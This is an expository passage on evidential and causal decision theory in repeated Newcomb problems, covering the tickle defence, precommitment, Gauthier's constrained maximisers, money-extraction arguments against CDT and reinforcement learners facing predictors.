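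Once subjects had settled on threshold strategies, the first defection also moved earlier in every treatment. The best reply to a partner who will start defecting in round seven is to start in round six, so players who keep adjusting to one another go through backward induction one step at a time. The process was slow. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation declined first in round eight, then in round seven, then in round six, but even by the thirtieth game it was not falling in round one. Simulations based on the subjects' learning suggest that some cooperation could survive much longer where conditions favour it.

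A reputation model with a fixed prior doesn't by itself predict that defection will keep starting earlier. It could if the prior instead fell as subjects gradually came to think fewer of their partners were conditional cooperators. But in the boxes example, each halving of the prior lengthened the uncertain period by about one round, so even a large change in beliefs would move the start of defection only slightly.

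In most of the treatments that Embrey and colleagues reanalysed, cooperation in the last round was close to zero or soon became low. CDT recommends defecting in the last round, but these results aren't strong evidence against EDT. In the easy version of their own experiment, an evidential reasoner should cooperate in the last round only if she is more than about 77% confident that her partner will choose as she does, or about 86% in the difficult version. Subjects who had repeatedly seen partners defect at the end, sometimes after cooperating themselves, had little reason for such confidence.

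## What a long record teaches the agent about itself

Repetition can remove an evidential reasoner's reason to one-box, even though it gives a causal reasoner a reason to one-box when current choices affect later predictions. EDT favours one-boxing because the choice is evidence that the opaque box contains the money. But an agent that has made the same choice many times may already know its own character so well that one more choice gives it almost no new evidence about the box.

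Against the copying predictor, the agent could work out from memory what was in the box. An inspecting predictor doesn't use the record, but the agent may still be able to infer from it what the predictor found.

### The tickle defence

Philosophers first applied this idea to introspection, not memory. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) illustrates it with an agent who feels a tickle in one finger only if the predictor has filled the box. Once the agent has checked for the tickle, its choice gives no further evidence about the box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Most agents have no such tickle, but Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a sophisticated agent always has a substitute in the knowledge of its own beliefs and desires. Philosophers call this knowledge a metatickle and the argument the tickle defence.

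Eells assumed that a common cause, such as the lesion in the smoking example, can make a rational person smoke only by giving him beliefs and desires that make smoking the best choice. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out what follows. Let $C$ be the lesion, $A$ the act of smoking and $T$ a full description of the person's beliefs and desires. Given $T$, the lesion makes no further difference to whether he smokes:

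$$P(A \mid T \wedge C) = P(A \mid T \wedge \neg C).$$

If the agent is certain of $T$, we can drop it from the formula, leaving $P(A \mid C) = P(A \mid \neg C)$. Independence is symmetric, so $P(C \mid A) = P(C \mid \neg A)$. Someone who already knows how much he wants a cigarette learns nothing about the lesion by lighting one. EDT then recommends smoking and, by the same reasoning, taking both boxes.

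Lewis accepted that a fully rational agent who knew himself this well could not face a Newcomb problem, but he objected that decision theory should also advise people who can't tell how strong their desires are until they act. A record can help these people because it requires only memory. For example, a man who is unsure how much he likes smoking can still count the cigarettes he has smoked.

Neal doubts that the lesion has to work through beliefs and desires. He imagines a world in which everyone wants to smoke and everyone knows that smoking is correlated with cancer but doesn't cause it. Interviewers find no difference between the desires of smokers and non-smokers. The lesion must then work by inclining people towards a decision rule that leads them to smoke, such as CDT. Eells thought a common cause couldn't affect which rule a rational person uses. Neal replies that this holds only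 if nobody makes mistakes about decision theory, and the long dispute over Newcomb's problem suggests that careful people do make them. In Neal's world, a person couldn't learn whether he had the lesion by looking for a craving, but he might by remembering how he had decided in similar cases.

### Twelve rounds of one-boxing

An example shows how quickly a record can have this effect. Suppose an agent has a fixed chance $\theta$ of one-boxing in each round. The predictor knows $\theta$ and fills the opaque box in every round if $\theta$ is above one half, and in no round otherwise. The agent at first considers every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1 equally likely. Nobody opens the opaque boxes until the game is over, and in each round the agent cares only about that round's money.

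After $n$ rounds of one-boxing and none of two-boxing, Bayes' rule gives $\theta$ the probability density $(n+1)\theta^n$. One-boxing again would change this to $(n+2)\theta^{n+1}$, while two-boxing would change it to $(n+1)(n+2)\theta^n(1-\theta)$. The probability that $\theta$ is above one half, and so that the box is full, is therefore

$$1 - \frac{1}{2^{n+2}} \ \text{ given one-boxing}, \qquad 1 - \frac{n+3}{2^{n+2}} \ \text{ given two-boxing}.$$

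One-boxing rather than two-boxing raises the probability of a full box by

$$\frac{n+2}{2^{n+2}}.$$

EDT recommends one-boxing if this difference, multiplied by M, is more than K.

| Earlier rounds, all one-boxing | Chance of a full box if the agent takes one | Chance if it takes both | Value of the difference | EDT recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | $500,000 | One box |
| 5 | 99.2% | 93.8% | $54,688 | One box |
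| 10 | 99.98% | 99.7% | $2,930 | One box |
| 11 | 99.99% | 99.8% | $1,587 | One box |
| 12 | 99.99% | 99.9% | $854 | Both boxes |

In the first round, the agent faces an ordinary Newcomb problem with a predictor that is right 75% of the time. CDT recommends taking both boxes in this and every later round, since the agent cannot change $\theta$. EDT recommends taking only the opaque box for the first twelve rounds. In the thirteenth, the agent is so sure of finding a million dollars that EDT also recommends taking the extra thousand.

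A long record doesn't have this effect if it is mixed. After $n$ rounds of one-boxing and $m$ of two-boxing, the difference becomes

$$\binom{n+m+2}{n+1}\frac{1}{2^{n+m+2}},$$

which is the chance of getting exactly $n+1$ heads in $n+m+2$ tosses of a fair coin. After fifty rounds of each, it is still about 0.079. One-boxing is then worth about $79,000 as news, because the agent still can't tell on which side of one half its propensity lies.

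The agreement in the thirteenth round also does not last. Taking both boxes ends the agent's perfect record and raises the difference from 0.0009 to 0.0032. EDT then recommends one-boxing for three more rounds before recommending both boxes again.

### Later rounds and opened boxes

If the agent also cares about money from later rounds, EDT recommends one-boxing for longer. The same propensity determines what is in every box, so one-boxing today is evidence that the later boxes are full too. At a discount factor of 0.9, a full box in this round and every later one is worth $10 million today, while one-boxing still costs only $1,000. If we hold later choices fixed, EDT recommends one-boxing up to $n = 15$ and two-boxing from $n = 16$. The switch to two-boxing is delayed only briefly because each time the agent one-boxes, the value of the next one-boxing as evidence falls by almost half.

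Because the earlier boxes are still closed, one-boxing now can also give an agent that cares about its total winnings good news about what those boxes contain. In a game of a hundred rounds without discounting, EDT recommends one-boxing up to $n = 19$. In that last round of one-boxing, the news is worth $1,001, and part of it concerns boxes the agent has already taken. CDT gives the agent no reason to give up $1,000 for evidence that it already has a lot of money.

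If the agent opens each box when taking it, the disagreement ends much sooner. If the first opaque box is full, $\theta$ must be above one half, so all the others are full too. If it is empty, they are all empty. Either way, the agent can learn nothing more about the boxes from its later choices, and EDT recommends taking both from the second round on.

Before the first round, an evidential reasoner would rather not learn whether its propensity is above or below one half, though a causal reasoner would be happy to learn this for free. If the evidential reasoner were told, it would take both boxes whatever the answer, for an average of $501,000. Without the information, EDT values one-boxing at $750,000, so the reasoner would pay up to $249,000 to avoid finding out.

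### Does the record still describe the agent?

An agent that found the first box full and then took both boxes 99 times would hardly have a propensity to one-box. The example treats each choice as a random draw from a fixed propensity, but an agent that follows EDT doesn't choose at random. It one-boxes in the first twelve rounds because it calculates that this is the better choice, and it would do so whatever $\theta$ was. If it realises this, it can't use those choices to learn about $\theta$. Taking both boxes in the thirteenth round because of its good record would also be a new kind of choice, which the record may not help to predict.

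The record is a better guide for someone who has always one-boxed out of habit and now stops to think for the first time. If the predictor looked only at her habits, she can infer from her record that the box is almost certainly full, and two-boxing now doesn't change that. But if the predictor worked out how she would reason after years of one-boxing, she can't infer its prediction from her habits. Her decision to two-box because of her record could then be strong evidence that the box is empty, and EDT might again recommend one-boxing.

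A predictor that detects last-minute changes of mind causes a similar difficulty. Richard Jeffrey, who developed the standard version of EDT, proposed for a time that agents should make only ratifiable choices, which are choices that still look best when the agent assumes he has finally decided on them. He hoped that, given a prisoner's decision, his act would provide no further evidence about what a similar prisoner would do, so that defecting would be the ratifiable choice for both. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (Sobel 1986) discusses a counterexample that Jeffrey credited to Bas van Fraassen. Suppose that whatever might stop one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably stop the other too. Then, even after a prisoner has decided, what he actually does is evidence of what the other will do, and cooperating is the ratifiable choice.

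Sobel finds this hard to believe of two prisoners, since a stroke or a dose of truth serum would have to affect both of them or neither. It is easier to believe of a predictor that can examine the agent for signs of wavering. Suppose that in each round the predictor reads the present choice perfectly with probability $q$, and otherwise relies on the agent's propensity. After $n$ rounds of one-boxing, the difference becomes

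$$q + (1-q)\frac{n+2}{2^{n+2}}.$$

As the record grows, this approaches $q$ instead of zero. If the predictor detects at least one change of mind in a hundred, the opaque box's expected contents are always at least $10,000 higher given one-boxing than given two-boxing, so EDT never recommends taking both boxes.

### Deliberating until the news runs out

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how an agent comes to know its own beliefs and desires. In the 1980s, Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as a process that can produce this knowledge. The agent assigns a probability to each of its choices, and becomes more confident that it will choose whichever act currently has the higher expected value. But its choice is also evidence about the box, so the agent then has to recalculate the expected values.

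In Newcomb's problem, which way the agent leans depends on the gap between the probability of a full box given one-boxing and the probability given two-boxing. EDT favours one-boxing if the gap is above 0.001. With a predictor that is right 90% of the time, the gap starts at 0.8. If it stayed there, deliberation would almost always lead to one-boxing. Skyrms modelled Eells's idea by assuming that the gap shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of what it will do.

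Skyrms found that deliberation could still end in indecision. An agent that begins undecided leans towards one-boxing because the gap is wide. The gap narrows as the agent becomes more confident, and when it reaches 0.001 the two acts have the same expected value, so the agent has no reason to move further. For example, if the gap is $3.2x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the agent's probability of two-boxing, the agent stops when it is about 99.97% sure that it will take one box. It becomes certain of two-boxing only if it was almost certain of two-boxing from the start.

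Eells replied in 1984 with a model in which the agent also feels an urgency to decide. Huttegger objects that the agent's attitude to delay is not part of the preferences EDT applies to, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. Huttegger also finds it unclear why urgency would favour two boxes over one.

His own solution lets the gap keep shrinking for as long as the agent deliberates, whichever act it currently favours. Suppose each step of reflection halves the gap. From 0.8, it falls to 0.0016 after nine steps and 0.0008 after ten. The agent leans towards one-boxing for the first nine steps. After that, two-boxing always has the higher expected value, so the agent turns towards it and eventually becomes certain that it will take both boxes. A dozen rounds of play had the same effect on the agent with a fixed propensity.

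Huttegger argues that the result doesn't depend on the exact speed or path of deliberation. The gap doesn't have to close completely, as long as it becomes small enough for the agent to start leaning toward the other act. He thinks Skyrms's agent stops deliberating too soon. As long as its choice is still evidence about what is in the box, the agent may have more to learn by thinking, even if the two acts look equally good.

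However, the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the gap shrinks, and the agent may have reason to doubt that assumption. Huttegger agrees that the assumption can fail if the agent thinks the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent can discover itself. He says such an agent doesn't see itself as acting "with integrity", because something besides its beliefs, desires and decision rule influences its choice. But the predictor in Newcomb's problem may have been right about many people who had plenty of time to think. If they deliberated as carefully as the agent does, the predictor's success is evidence that their reflection didn't close the gap.

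#### Why dominance matters

Even when reflection closes the gap in one problem, the two theories may give different advice in others. Sobel describes a filmgoer who would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that it has sold out. He believes the cinema flashes a subliminal signal whenever there is popcorn, and he is almost certain that he will go to buy some only if the signal influences him. Going would therefore be a sign that there is popcorn, so EDT recommends going. As he deliberates, he becomes more confident that he will go, and so more confident that there is popcorn.

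By the end of his deliberation, the filmgoer's choice may give him no further evidence about the popcorn, but only because he is already sure it is there. Sobel thinks he should stay in his seat, which is what CDT recommends given his original beliefs. In Newcomb's problem, it doesn't matter if deliberation changes what the agent believes about the box, because taking both boxes pays more whatever is in it. The filmgoer has no option that is better whether or not there is popcorn. Remembering earlier visits wouldn't help him, since the signal depends on whether there is popcorn tonight.

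Khan finds a similar limit in Death in Damascus. A traveller learns that Death will come for her tomorrow in whichever city he has predicted she will be. She can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. Survival is worth 10 to her, and fleeing lowers her payoff by 1. EDT recommends staying, since Death will probably find her anyway and staying avoids that loss. Under CDT, leaning towards either city makes the other look safer. James Joyce's version of CDT recommends fleeing with probability 0.474, if she has a way to randomise. Khan shows that Huttegger's method can't reliably make EDT agree with this answer, because the result depends on how the correlation disappears during deliberation. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, every way of closing the gap between EDT and CDT leads to two-boxing.

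### What a participant knows that the predictor doesn't

When an agent has private knowledge, a predictor's general accuracy can be a poor guide to its accuracy about that agent. Neal therefore stipulates that in Newcomb's problem, nothing the participant knows changes the probability of a correct prediction, given either choice. Suppose half of all participants one-box with probability 0.8 and the other half with probability 0.2. A predictor that can tell the two groups apart is right 80% of the time. But a participant who has decided to randomise and one-box with probability 0.8 can work out that his box is full whichever choice he makes.

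Neal examines this condition in detail for predictors that sort people into categories. A predictor that forecasts the majority choice in each category is usually more accurate about one kind of participant than the other. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% one-box, and the rest belong to a category in which 55% do. Majority forecasts are then right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To be equally accurate about both, the predictor has to randomise. The highest accuracy it can reach for both groups is 77%, which requires forecasting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for about 14% of people in the larger one.

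A participant learns nothing about the box's contents from her choice if she knows her category and how often the predictor forecasts one-boxing for it. If she has no idea which category she is in, as is plausible when categories depend on brain volume or gene variants, the stated accuracy applies to her exactly. Some participants fall between these cases because they know their category but not how people in it usually choose. Their own choice is then evidence of what similar people do, and so of the forecast.

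For these participants, Neal starts with a probability distribution over the share of one-boxers in each category and removes the combinations that would make the stated accuracy impossible. He then updates it on the participant's own choice. The table gives some of his results for a predictor with two categories and an overall accuracy of 70%, followed by figures for the agent that has one-boxed twelve times. The last column shows how much one-boxing raises the chance of a full box.

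| What the participant knows | Prediction correct if she takes one box | Prediction correct if she takes both | Rise in the chance of a full box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her category, which includes half of all people | 70% | 70% | 40 points |
| Her category, which includes 20% of people | 63.1% | 63.1% | 26.2 points |
| Her category, which includes half of all people, and a private trait that 20% of people share | 56.2% | 56.2% | 12.4 points |
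| Her category, which includes 20% of people, in a population where she expects most people to take both boxes | 76.9% | 28.7% | 5.6 points |
| Her propensity, from twelve rounds of one-boxing | 99.99% | 0.09% | 0.09 points |

The private trait could be having read Nozick's paper, or having developed a headache while deliberating. Neal considers knowledge of such traits the biggest threat to his condition, because real people know a great deal about themselves. He thinks a predictor could reduce the problem by keeping its categories secret, or by making them so narrow that a participant's unusual traits are common within her own category.

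Even when Neal's condition is broken, EDT recommends two-boxing only if one-boxing raises the chance of a full box by less than 0.1 percentage points. Only the agent with the long record meets this requirement. Under EDT, even the participant who expects the predictor to be wrong 71% of the time if she takes both boxes should take just one. Ordinary self-knowledge is a much weaker substitute for a tickle than a consistent record in the same problem.

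Other people's choices can sometimes serve as such a record. In what Neal calls the impersonal Newcomb problem, the predictor makes the same forecast for everyone and fills every opaque box if more than half of the population would one-box. Suppose participants know only that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and at first consider these equally likely. A participant who sees herself as typical should think that a full box has probability 0.8 if she takes one box and 0.2 if she takes both. EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, although within any one population two-boxers always leave with a thousand dollars more than one-boxers. If she watches other typical participants choose before her, each one-boxer she sees multiplies the odds of a full box by four. After she has seen five people take one box and nobody take both, the expected contents of her opaque box are still about $3,600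 higher if she takes one box than if she takes both. After a sixth one-boxer, the difference is $915, which is less than the $1,000 she would give up, so EDT recommends taking both boxes.

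## Choosing a policy instead of a single act

After a dozen rounds of one-boxing, an evidential reasoner may take both boxes, but it will be glad to have been the kind of agent whose boxes are full. A causal reasoner could also want to be that kind of agent. If it can change its character or commit to one-boxing before the predictor examines it, the change affects what goes into the box, and that effect counts fully under CDT.

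*Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* describes an agent that can pay $300,000, before the prediction, to sign a contract that makes it pay $2,000 if it takes both boxes. After signing, taking both boxes leaves it $1,000 worse off than taking one, whatever the opaque box holds. A causal reasoner who has signed will therefore one-box, the predictor will fill the box, and the agent will end up with $700,000. If the agent doesn't sign, it will take both boxes, and with a predictor that is right 99% of the time, it can expect only $11,000. On those figures, the contract is worth up to $989,000 to it. An evidential reasoner doesn't sign, because it expects to one-box anyway and average $990,000 without paying for the contract.

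An hour after the prediction, a causal reasoner should refuse the same contract even if it is free, because signing would cost it the thousand dollars without changing what is in the opaque box.

Simon Burgess divides the problem into two stages, which fits this reversal. While the predictor is still gathering information, the player can influence the forecast and should commit to one-boxing. Once the predictor has all its information, the player should take both boxes. Burgess stresses that decisions in the earlier stage settle who gets nearly all the money. But some players never have an earlier stage. The predictor might rely on the player's DNA at birth or, in an example from Meacham's *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), make its forecast before the player is born.

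CDT can therefore recommend acquiring a disposition and later recommend acting against it. Causal theorists such as Allan Gibbard and William Harper replied that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Lewis, who quotes them in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), prefers to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, because the act doesn't cause the reward.

### Binding oneself

Gibbard and Harper also showed that evidential reasoners can end up poor in the same way. In their example, both boxes are transparent. EDT and CDT each recommend taking both, whatever the agent sees, so the predictor leaves out the million and the agent gets a thousand dollars. An agent who would leave the thousand behind even when she can see the million will usually find the million there. Before seeing the boxes, an evidential reasoner would pay to bind herself to one-boxing, but after seeing them she would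 regret it, because her choice would no longer give her evidence about their contents.

Playing many rounds does not always help. Meacham discusses an example by Frank Arntzenius in which the Yankees play the Red Sox ten times and have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether the bet will win.

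A causal reasoner ignores the announcement because it has no effect on the game. He backs the Yankees every time and can expect to finish $7 ahead. An evidential reasoner who hears that she will win prefers the Red Sox because she will win $2. If she hears that she will lose, she still prefers them because she will lose only $1. She therefore backs the Red Sox all ten times and can expect to finish $7 behind. Before the series, she would have committed herself to backing the Yankees throughout. Her bets don't influence later games or announcements, so she faces the same kind of choice in every round.

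Binding could mean having an extra option that leads directly to a plan's outcome, as the contract nearly does, or having the willpower to carry out the plan. Meacham points out that willpower alone doesn't help an agent who always follows CDT or EDT. She would have to stop following her theory to carry out a plan that it rules out when the time comes.

Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne suggested that a theory is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham disagrees. A problem with a binding option is a different problem, and a theory's good advice there doesn't excuse its bad advice in the original. The excuse would work if no theory could do better without binding, but he describes one that can. His *cohesive decision theory* tells an agent to do whatever she would have wanted to bind herself to do. It gives each complete strategy $s$ the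 value

$$\sum_w P_0(w : s)\, u_0(w),$$

where $w$ ranges over possible worlds, and $P_0$ and $u_0$ are the agent's initial probabilities and utilities. The colon stands for either evidential conditioning or its causal counterpart. The agent then performs the act that the best strategy assigns to her present situation, even if she never made a plan.

Under the evidential version, she leaves the thousand dollars in its transparent box even though she can see the million. The causal version recommends this only if her strategy could have influenced the prediction. The recommendation also depends on which beliefs count as initial. Meacham finds it arbitrary to use the first beliefs a person happened to have, and prefers the probabilities she ought to have with no evidence. But the right act may then depend on what she should have believed about such boxes before she knew anything about the world.

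### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier used dispositions to defend morality. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he held that a disposition is rational if no alternative would serve its owner better. He compared straightforward maximisers, who do whatever is best for themselves in each situation, with constrained maximisers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate, even when they could gain by defecting.

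Suppose I play Lewis's version of the prisoner's dilemma with a constrained maximiser. She declines the thousand if she thinks I am also a constrained maximiser, and she judges people correctly with probability $R$. If I am a constrained maximiser and trust her, I decline as well and can expect $RM$. If I am a straightforward maximiser, I take the thousand and can expect $(1-R)M + K$. Being a constrained maximiser is better when $R$ exceeds 0.5005.

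EDT's calculation for Newcomb's problem gave the same threshold, but here a causal reasoner can accept it, because his disposition causes the impression the other player forms of him. He should become a constrained maximiser if he can do so before she judges him. Once she has made up her mind, CDT recommends that he take the thousand. Gauthier thinks declining the thousand is still rational, because it comes from a rational disposition.

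Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, renews an earlier attempt to refute Gauthier. He notes that Gauthier accepts that acting morally may be worse for us, and that we may know this. *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* explains why a disposition's usefulness may not be enough to make acting on it rational. If someone rewarded you whenever you honestly believed the conclusion of a fallacious argument, you would benefit from being gullible, but the argument would still be bad. Gauthier's defenders could reply that beliefs are meant to be true, while acts are meant to serve our ends. Even so, the example shows that we need a separate argument to conclude that an act is rational because it comes from a useful disposition.

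Gauthier's view makes the most difference when a partner will meet us only once and has already judged us. If we will meet her again, our act influences what she thinks of us next time, so straightforward maximisers have a reason to cooperate too.

### One round between two predictions

Burgess's two stages overlap when the game repeats. Suppose a predictor scans the agent's brain every evening and fills the next day's box if it predicts one-boxing. On Wednesday morning, the agent can no longer influence Wednesday's box but can still influence Thursday's.

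On Tuesday evening, the agent could still influence Wednesday's box. If the scan is right 99% of the time, a firm resolution to one-box would have raised the chance of a full box from 1% to 99%, which is worth $980,000. By Wednesday morning, it is too late to affect that day's box. Considering that box alone, taking both boxes is better by $1,000.

Wednesday's choice also affects the habits the predictor will scan that evening. If taking both boxes would lower the chance of a full box on Thursday by 30 percentage points, it would cost the agent an expected $270,000 at a discount factor of 0.9. A causal reasoner therefore one-boxes on Wednesday, but only because of the effect on Thursday's box and any later ones.

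If Wednesday's round is the last, CDT recommends taking both boxes, no matter how firmly the agent resolved on Tuesday to take only one. It also recommends this if the agent can restore its habits before the evening scan, like Mackie's player who reforms before each game. Keeping the resolution has causal value only through its effect on what the agent will be like at the next scan.

An agent that can bind itself before the last scan has a causal reason to do so for the last round as well. Binding can help even against the predictor that used backward induction from a known tenth round, where a causal reasoner found all ten boxes empty and left with $10,000. Suppose that before the first forecast the agent signs a contract to pay $2,000 each time it takes both boxes, and the predictor knows this. One-boxing is then the better choice in every round, so the predictor fills all ten boxes. The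 contract raises the agent's earnings to $10 million, so it is worth up to $9,990,000.

### What a whole policy is evidence of

A causal reasoner wants to choose a policy early because an early choice can have more effects. An evidential reasoner may act differently when considering a whole policy instead of only the next act, even if choosing the policy has no additional effects, because the policy may be evidence of something that the next act alone doesn't indicate.

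*Sequential Extensions* defines two forms of EDT for an agent that alternately acts and observes. Let $a$ be its next act, $e$ what it then observes, $u(e)$ the immediate payoff, and $\pi$ its policy from now until the end of its life. Let $V'$ be the value of continuing with that policy after observing $e$. The form that conditions on the next action gives the policy the value

$$\sum_e P(e \mid \text{past}, a)\,[u(e) + V'],$$

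while the form that conditions on the whole policy uses

$$\sum_e P(e \mid \text{past}, \pi)\,[u(e) + V'].$$

CDT replaces the probability with $P(e \mid \text{past}, do(a))$. It has only one natural sequential form, because later acts can't affect what the agent observes next, and an act fixed by intervention provides no evidence about earlier events. A CDT agent can still learn about hidden facts from its *past* acts.

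The two forms of EDT disagree in an example about a parasite that makes people like cats. Half of all agents have it. An agent can see a doctor, who cures the parasite, but this lowers the agent's utility by 4. Untreated, the illness lowers an infected agent's utility by 10. Among agents who don't see the doctor, healthy ones always meet a kitten and infected ones meet it 20% of the time. Petting the kitten adds 1 to an agent's utility. Infected agents who meet it pet it 80% of the time, and healthy ones 20% of the time.

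An evidential reasoner of either form would leave the kitten alone, because petting it would be evidence of having the parasite. A causal reasoner would pet it. The table shows the value each reasoner assigns to staying away from the doctor. Going has a value of −4.

| Theory | Chance of illness if the agent stays away | Value of staying away | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 50% | −4.40 | See the doctor |
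| EDT, conditioning on the next action | 43% | −4.29 | See the doctor |
| EDT, conditioning on the whole policy | 35% | −3.55 | Stay away |

An agent that chooses a policy takes its plan not to pet the kitten as evidence of health before it has met any kitten, whereas an agent that chooses a single act can take not petting as evidence only once the kitten is there. It seems a mistake to skip the doctor because of how one would treat a kitten, though a defender of EDT could say that a sincere plan is evidence about the planner.

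Evaluating policies instead of single acts can preserve EDT's reason to one-box in repeated Newcomb problems. In the earlier example, the agent had one-boxed twelve times, and its unknown propensity determined what was in every box. One more choice was such weak evidence about that propensity that EDT recommended taking both boxes. Suppose instead that twelve rounds remain and the agent compares plans for all of them. The chance that the boxes are full is almost 100% if it plans to one-box throughout, but only one half if it plans to take both boxes every time, because its complete record would then contain twelve choices of each kind. Without discounting, the best plan is to take both boxes in only three of the remaining rounds. Adding a fourth would bring in another $1,000 but lower the expected total contents of the twelve boxes by about $4,500.

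An agent that evaluates a policy by conditioning on it may still depart from that policy later. *Sequential Extensions* also considers an agent that can look into the opaque box before choosing. Under the policy form, looking and then one-boxing whatever it sees is worth $990,000, as much as one-boxing without looking. But after looking, the agent would rather take both boxes, so it can't expect to carry out that plan. The paper allows only policies that the agent would still prefer at every later step. Under this restriction, both forms of EDT recommend not looking.

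### Changing what one wants

Spohn, in *Strategic Rationality*, keeps the causal way of calculating and changes the agent's desires. Decision theorists usually treat a strategy as a plan for responding to events in the world. Spohn thinks it should also cover changes in the agent's beliefs and desires, and that the agent should judge which of its possible later points of view are superior and which inferior. Ulysses, for example, ordered his crew to tie him to the mast because he didn't trust the judgement he would have when he heard the Sirens.

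Spohn applies this to the prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds. Before a later round, a player may believe that her choice in it will be correlated with her partner's. When the round arrives, she treats his choice as independent of hers and sees no reason to cooperate. She can foresee this change and regard it as a trap. Spohn proposes that seeing the trap should lead her to change her utilities, so that in the later round each act keeps the value it had for her beforehand.

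Spohn says the same reasoning should apply to the iterated Newcomb problem. Suppose that before the tenth round, an agent expects the predictor to be right about that round with 90% probability. At that point, one-boxing is worth $900,000 and taking both boxes is worth $101,000. If the agent still uses those values when the round arrives, it one-boxes, even though it believes its choice doesn't affect what is in the box. It can one-box even in a round it knows is the last, where ordinary CDT recommends taking both. A single play has no earlier round from which to revalue the acts, and in this paper Spohn accepts two-boxing there.

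Spohn's own objection to another solution also applies to his proposal. He says that an authority who punishes defectors avoids the dilemma instead of solving it, because the players' utilities are no longer those of a dilemma. An agent who changes its own utilities also no longer faces the original problem, since it no longer wants only money. Spohn answers that rational insight produces the change, without any outside force. But the argument also assumes the correlation it needs. Belief in a later correlation makes the new utilities rational, and the new utilities make the correlation believable. Spohn calls this a kind of bootstrapping, but players who start without the belief cannot begin the process. He offers the argument only as a sketch that still needs formal work.

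### A sure loss in two steps

More rounds can also make CDT's recommendations look worse. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes a seller who offers two boxes for $1 each. A buyer may buy one box or neither. The day before, the seller put $3 in each box she predicted he would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

Whichever box he buys contains money with probability 0.25, so he loses 25 cents on average, and EDT recommends buying nothing. Under CDT, he uses his probabilities from before the choice. The seller can't have predicted that he would buy both boxes, so at least one of them has a probability of one half or more of containing $3. That box's causal expected value, after subtracting the price, is at least 50 cents. CDT therefore recommends buying a box, although he knows that he will regret it as soon as he pays.

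In a version with an earlier step, the seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale if the buyer pays her 20 cents. He knows that he will buy a box on Tuesday, and on Monday he expects, as an outside observer would, to lose an average of 25 cents on it. CDT therefore recommends paying the 20 cents. He is then certain to lose money, although he could have lost nothing by refusing both offers, as an evidential reasoner would.

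Arif Ahmed also argues that sequences of choices are a problem for CDT. As *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* explains, the simplest argument for two-boxing relies on the principle that you should not choose an act if you know an identifiable alternative would leave you better off. Ahmed holds that whatever supports this principle supports a similar one for sequences. Paying on Monday violates the sequential version, because the buyer knows that refusing twice would leave him 20 cents better off.

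Causal theorists can reply that the two decisions belong to different points of view, as they do when an agent pays to become a one-boxer and later wants to take both boxes. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that some inconsistency over time is harmless. In Newcomb's problem, the agent loses its influence over the box between the two decisions, and with transparent boxes, an evidential reasoner's choice stops being evidence about their contents once it has seen them. But nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller made her prediction on Sunday and the buyer learns nothing new. This is a strong answer, because Burgess's division can't explain why the buyer's view of his own purchase should change.

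A buyer could also toss a coin to make himself unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that CDT doesn't require him to, and that a seller who sees the coin could empty both boxes. She needs to predict his choice only slightly better than chance if she adjusts the sum in the boxes. People are often this predictable. One online program that plays rock-paper-scissors by studying past moves reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds.

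Another response is to modify CDT so that the buyer follows the policy he would have committed to before his first decision. He then refuses Monday's offer, because buying nothing on either day is better than paying to cancel. But the change doesn't help if Tuesday's sale is the only decision, and it makes the right act depend on irrelevant earlier choices. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, is scanned by a predictor on Friday, and faces Newcomb's boxes on Saturday. The modified theory tells the agent to one-box, because on Thursday it could still have influenced the scan. Without the peppermint decision, Saturday's decision is the agent's first, and it takes both boxes. If the predictor scans the agent again before each round of a repeated game, earlier rounds have the same effect as the peppermint decision, and the modified theory recommends one-boxing even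 in the last round.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also consider a cautious form of CDT, which uses several probability distributions and judges each option by the worst of them. It recommends buying nothing, because each box is probably empty under at least one distribution, and still recommends two-boxing in Newcomb's problem. This form of CDT avoids the loss and keeps dominance, but it replaces ordinary expected value.

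The scheme works only if the buyer doesn't know the prediction. Suppose the seller makes the offer every week, always predicts that the buyer will choose the same box as last time, and tells him so. The buyer can then make $2 each week by buying the other box. EDT also recommends this, because he remembers which box he bought last week and so knows which one is full.

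## Learning algorithms that face a predictor again and again

Unlike the agents discussed so far, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm doesn't know how the predictor works and doesn't follow a decision theory. It tries each option, keeps a running estimate of what each one pays, and increasingly chooses the one with the higher estimate. In repeated Newcomb problems, it may learn to take one box or both, depending on what the predictor bases its forecast on.

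### What the learner's averages show

Suppose the learner takes one box with probability $p$, and a random draw settles each choice. An inspecting predictor reads $p$ but can't foresee the draw, so it fills the opaque box with probability $p$. The average payoffs are then

$$\text{one box: } pM, \qquad \text{both: } pM + K.$$

Two-boxing pays K more at every value of $p$, so the learner gradually lowers $p$. Both payoffs fall as it does so, but two-boxing keeps its lead. Over all its choices, the learner averages

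$$p \cdot pM + (1-p)(pM + K) = pM + (1-p)K$$

per round, which is a million dollars at $p = 1$ and a thousand at $p = 0$. At every step the estimates favoured two-boxing by a thousand dollars, and following them cost the learner $999,000 a round.

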